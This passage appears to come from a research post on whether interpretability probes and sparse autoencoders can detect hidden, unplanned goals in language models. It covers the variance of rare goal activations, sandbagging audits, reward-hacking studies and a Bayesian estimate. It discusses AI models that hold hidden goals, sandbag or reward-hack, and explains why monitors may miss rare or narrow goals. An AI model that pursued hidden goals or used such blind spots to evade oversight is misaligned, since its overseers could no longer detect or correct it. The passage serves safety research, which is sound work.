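Evaluation awareness is a state that a model can be in at a particular moment. The internet contains many discussions of tests, and a researcher can write a contrastive pair for evaluation awareness in a minute. Much the same is true of lying. A goal may instead be a lasting disposition that is stored in the model's weights but absent from its activations most of the time, just as a person who is afraid of heights doesn't feel that fear on the ground.

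Rarity also makes a goal harder to find by searching without labels. Suppose that activations shift by a distance m along some direction whenever a goal is active, and that this happens on a share p of prompts. The shift then contributes

variance = p(1 − p)m²

If the goal is active on half the prompts, as a trigger might be in a backdoor experiment, the variance is 0.25m². If it is active on one prompt in a thousand, the variance is about 0.001m², which is 250 times smaller. Principal component analysis could find the first goal and miss the second, even though a probe trained with the right labels would separate both equally well.

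Sparse autoencoders can find rarer features, but someone still has to decide which ones are suspicious. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, the most active feature in the original Llama 3.3 70B during capability tests concerned refusing unethical requests, although none of the model's answers was an explicit refusal. The model was not sandbagging, but an auditor could easily have concluded from this feature that it was. Even a probe that works may not stay reliable, because training a model against it can change what the probe reads.

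Defenders of the analogy can reply that a goal must affect a model's momentary states whenever the model acts on it. This is true in a limited sense. If two copies of a model receive the same prompt and one acts differently because of a goal, their activations must differ somewhere before the output, and a researcher who could compare them would find the difference.

But the difference might represent only the chosen action and not the reason for it. It might also differ between situations. A model that aims to pass tests might represent a loophole in the code on one task and a careless reviewer on another, with no direction common to both. Researchers also rarely have a second copy of the model that lacks only the goal. Snapshots from earlier in training can help, as they did in Anthropic's comparison of two stages of Claude Sonnet 4.5, but training changes many other things between snapshots.

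Researchers can also look for a hidden goal before a model acts on it. When Beigi and colleagues asked their model about a fixed set of solutions, its answers showed that it understood the exploits even while it was barely hacking. A developer could similarly test a model on a broad, fixed set of situations throughout training and look for unexpected changes in its activations. This would work only if some of the situations brought out the goal, and a disposition as narrow as Oak's might appear only with exactly the right file format.

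### How much should this change our estimate?

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much the analogy might be worth. Let R be the claim that researchers can read states tied to unplanned goals from a few directions, and suppose that we initially give it a probability of 0.5. The evidence E is that probes find planted backdoors and partly detect evaluation awareness and deception. Suppose that E had a probability of 0.95 if R is true and 0.7 if R is false. By Bayes' rule,

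P(R | E) = (0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.7) ≈ 0.58

The estimate rises only from 0.50 to 0.58, because E was likely whether or not R is true. Backdoors have sharp triggers, and researchers have plenty of labelled examples of tests and lies, so probes could succeed on all of these even if unplanned goals had no common direction. Researchers may also be more likely to publish successes than failures, which would make published successes even less informative. Someone who gave E a probability of only 0.3 if R is false would reach 0.76. Optimists and sceptics therefore disagree mostly about how surprising the existing successes are.

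The reward-hacking studies deserve more weight than the planted backdoors because the models learned to hack without demonstrations, and the released models did so without any training by the researchers. But all three research teams knew they were looking for hacking when they chose their directions. A better test would use a model that had acquired an unplanned goal in ordinary training. Investigators who didn't know the goal would choose their directions and thresholds before other researchers established it from the model's behaviour.

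Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the investigators would succeed with probability 0.6 if R is true and 0.1 if it is false. If the estimate for R starts at 0.58, a success would raise it to about 0.89, and a failure would lower it to about 0.38.
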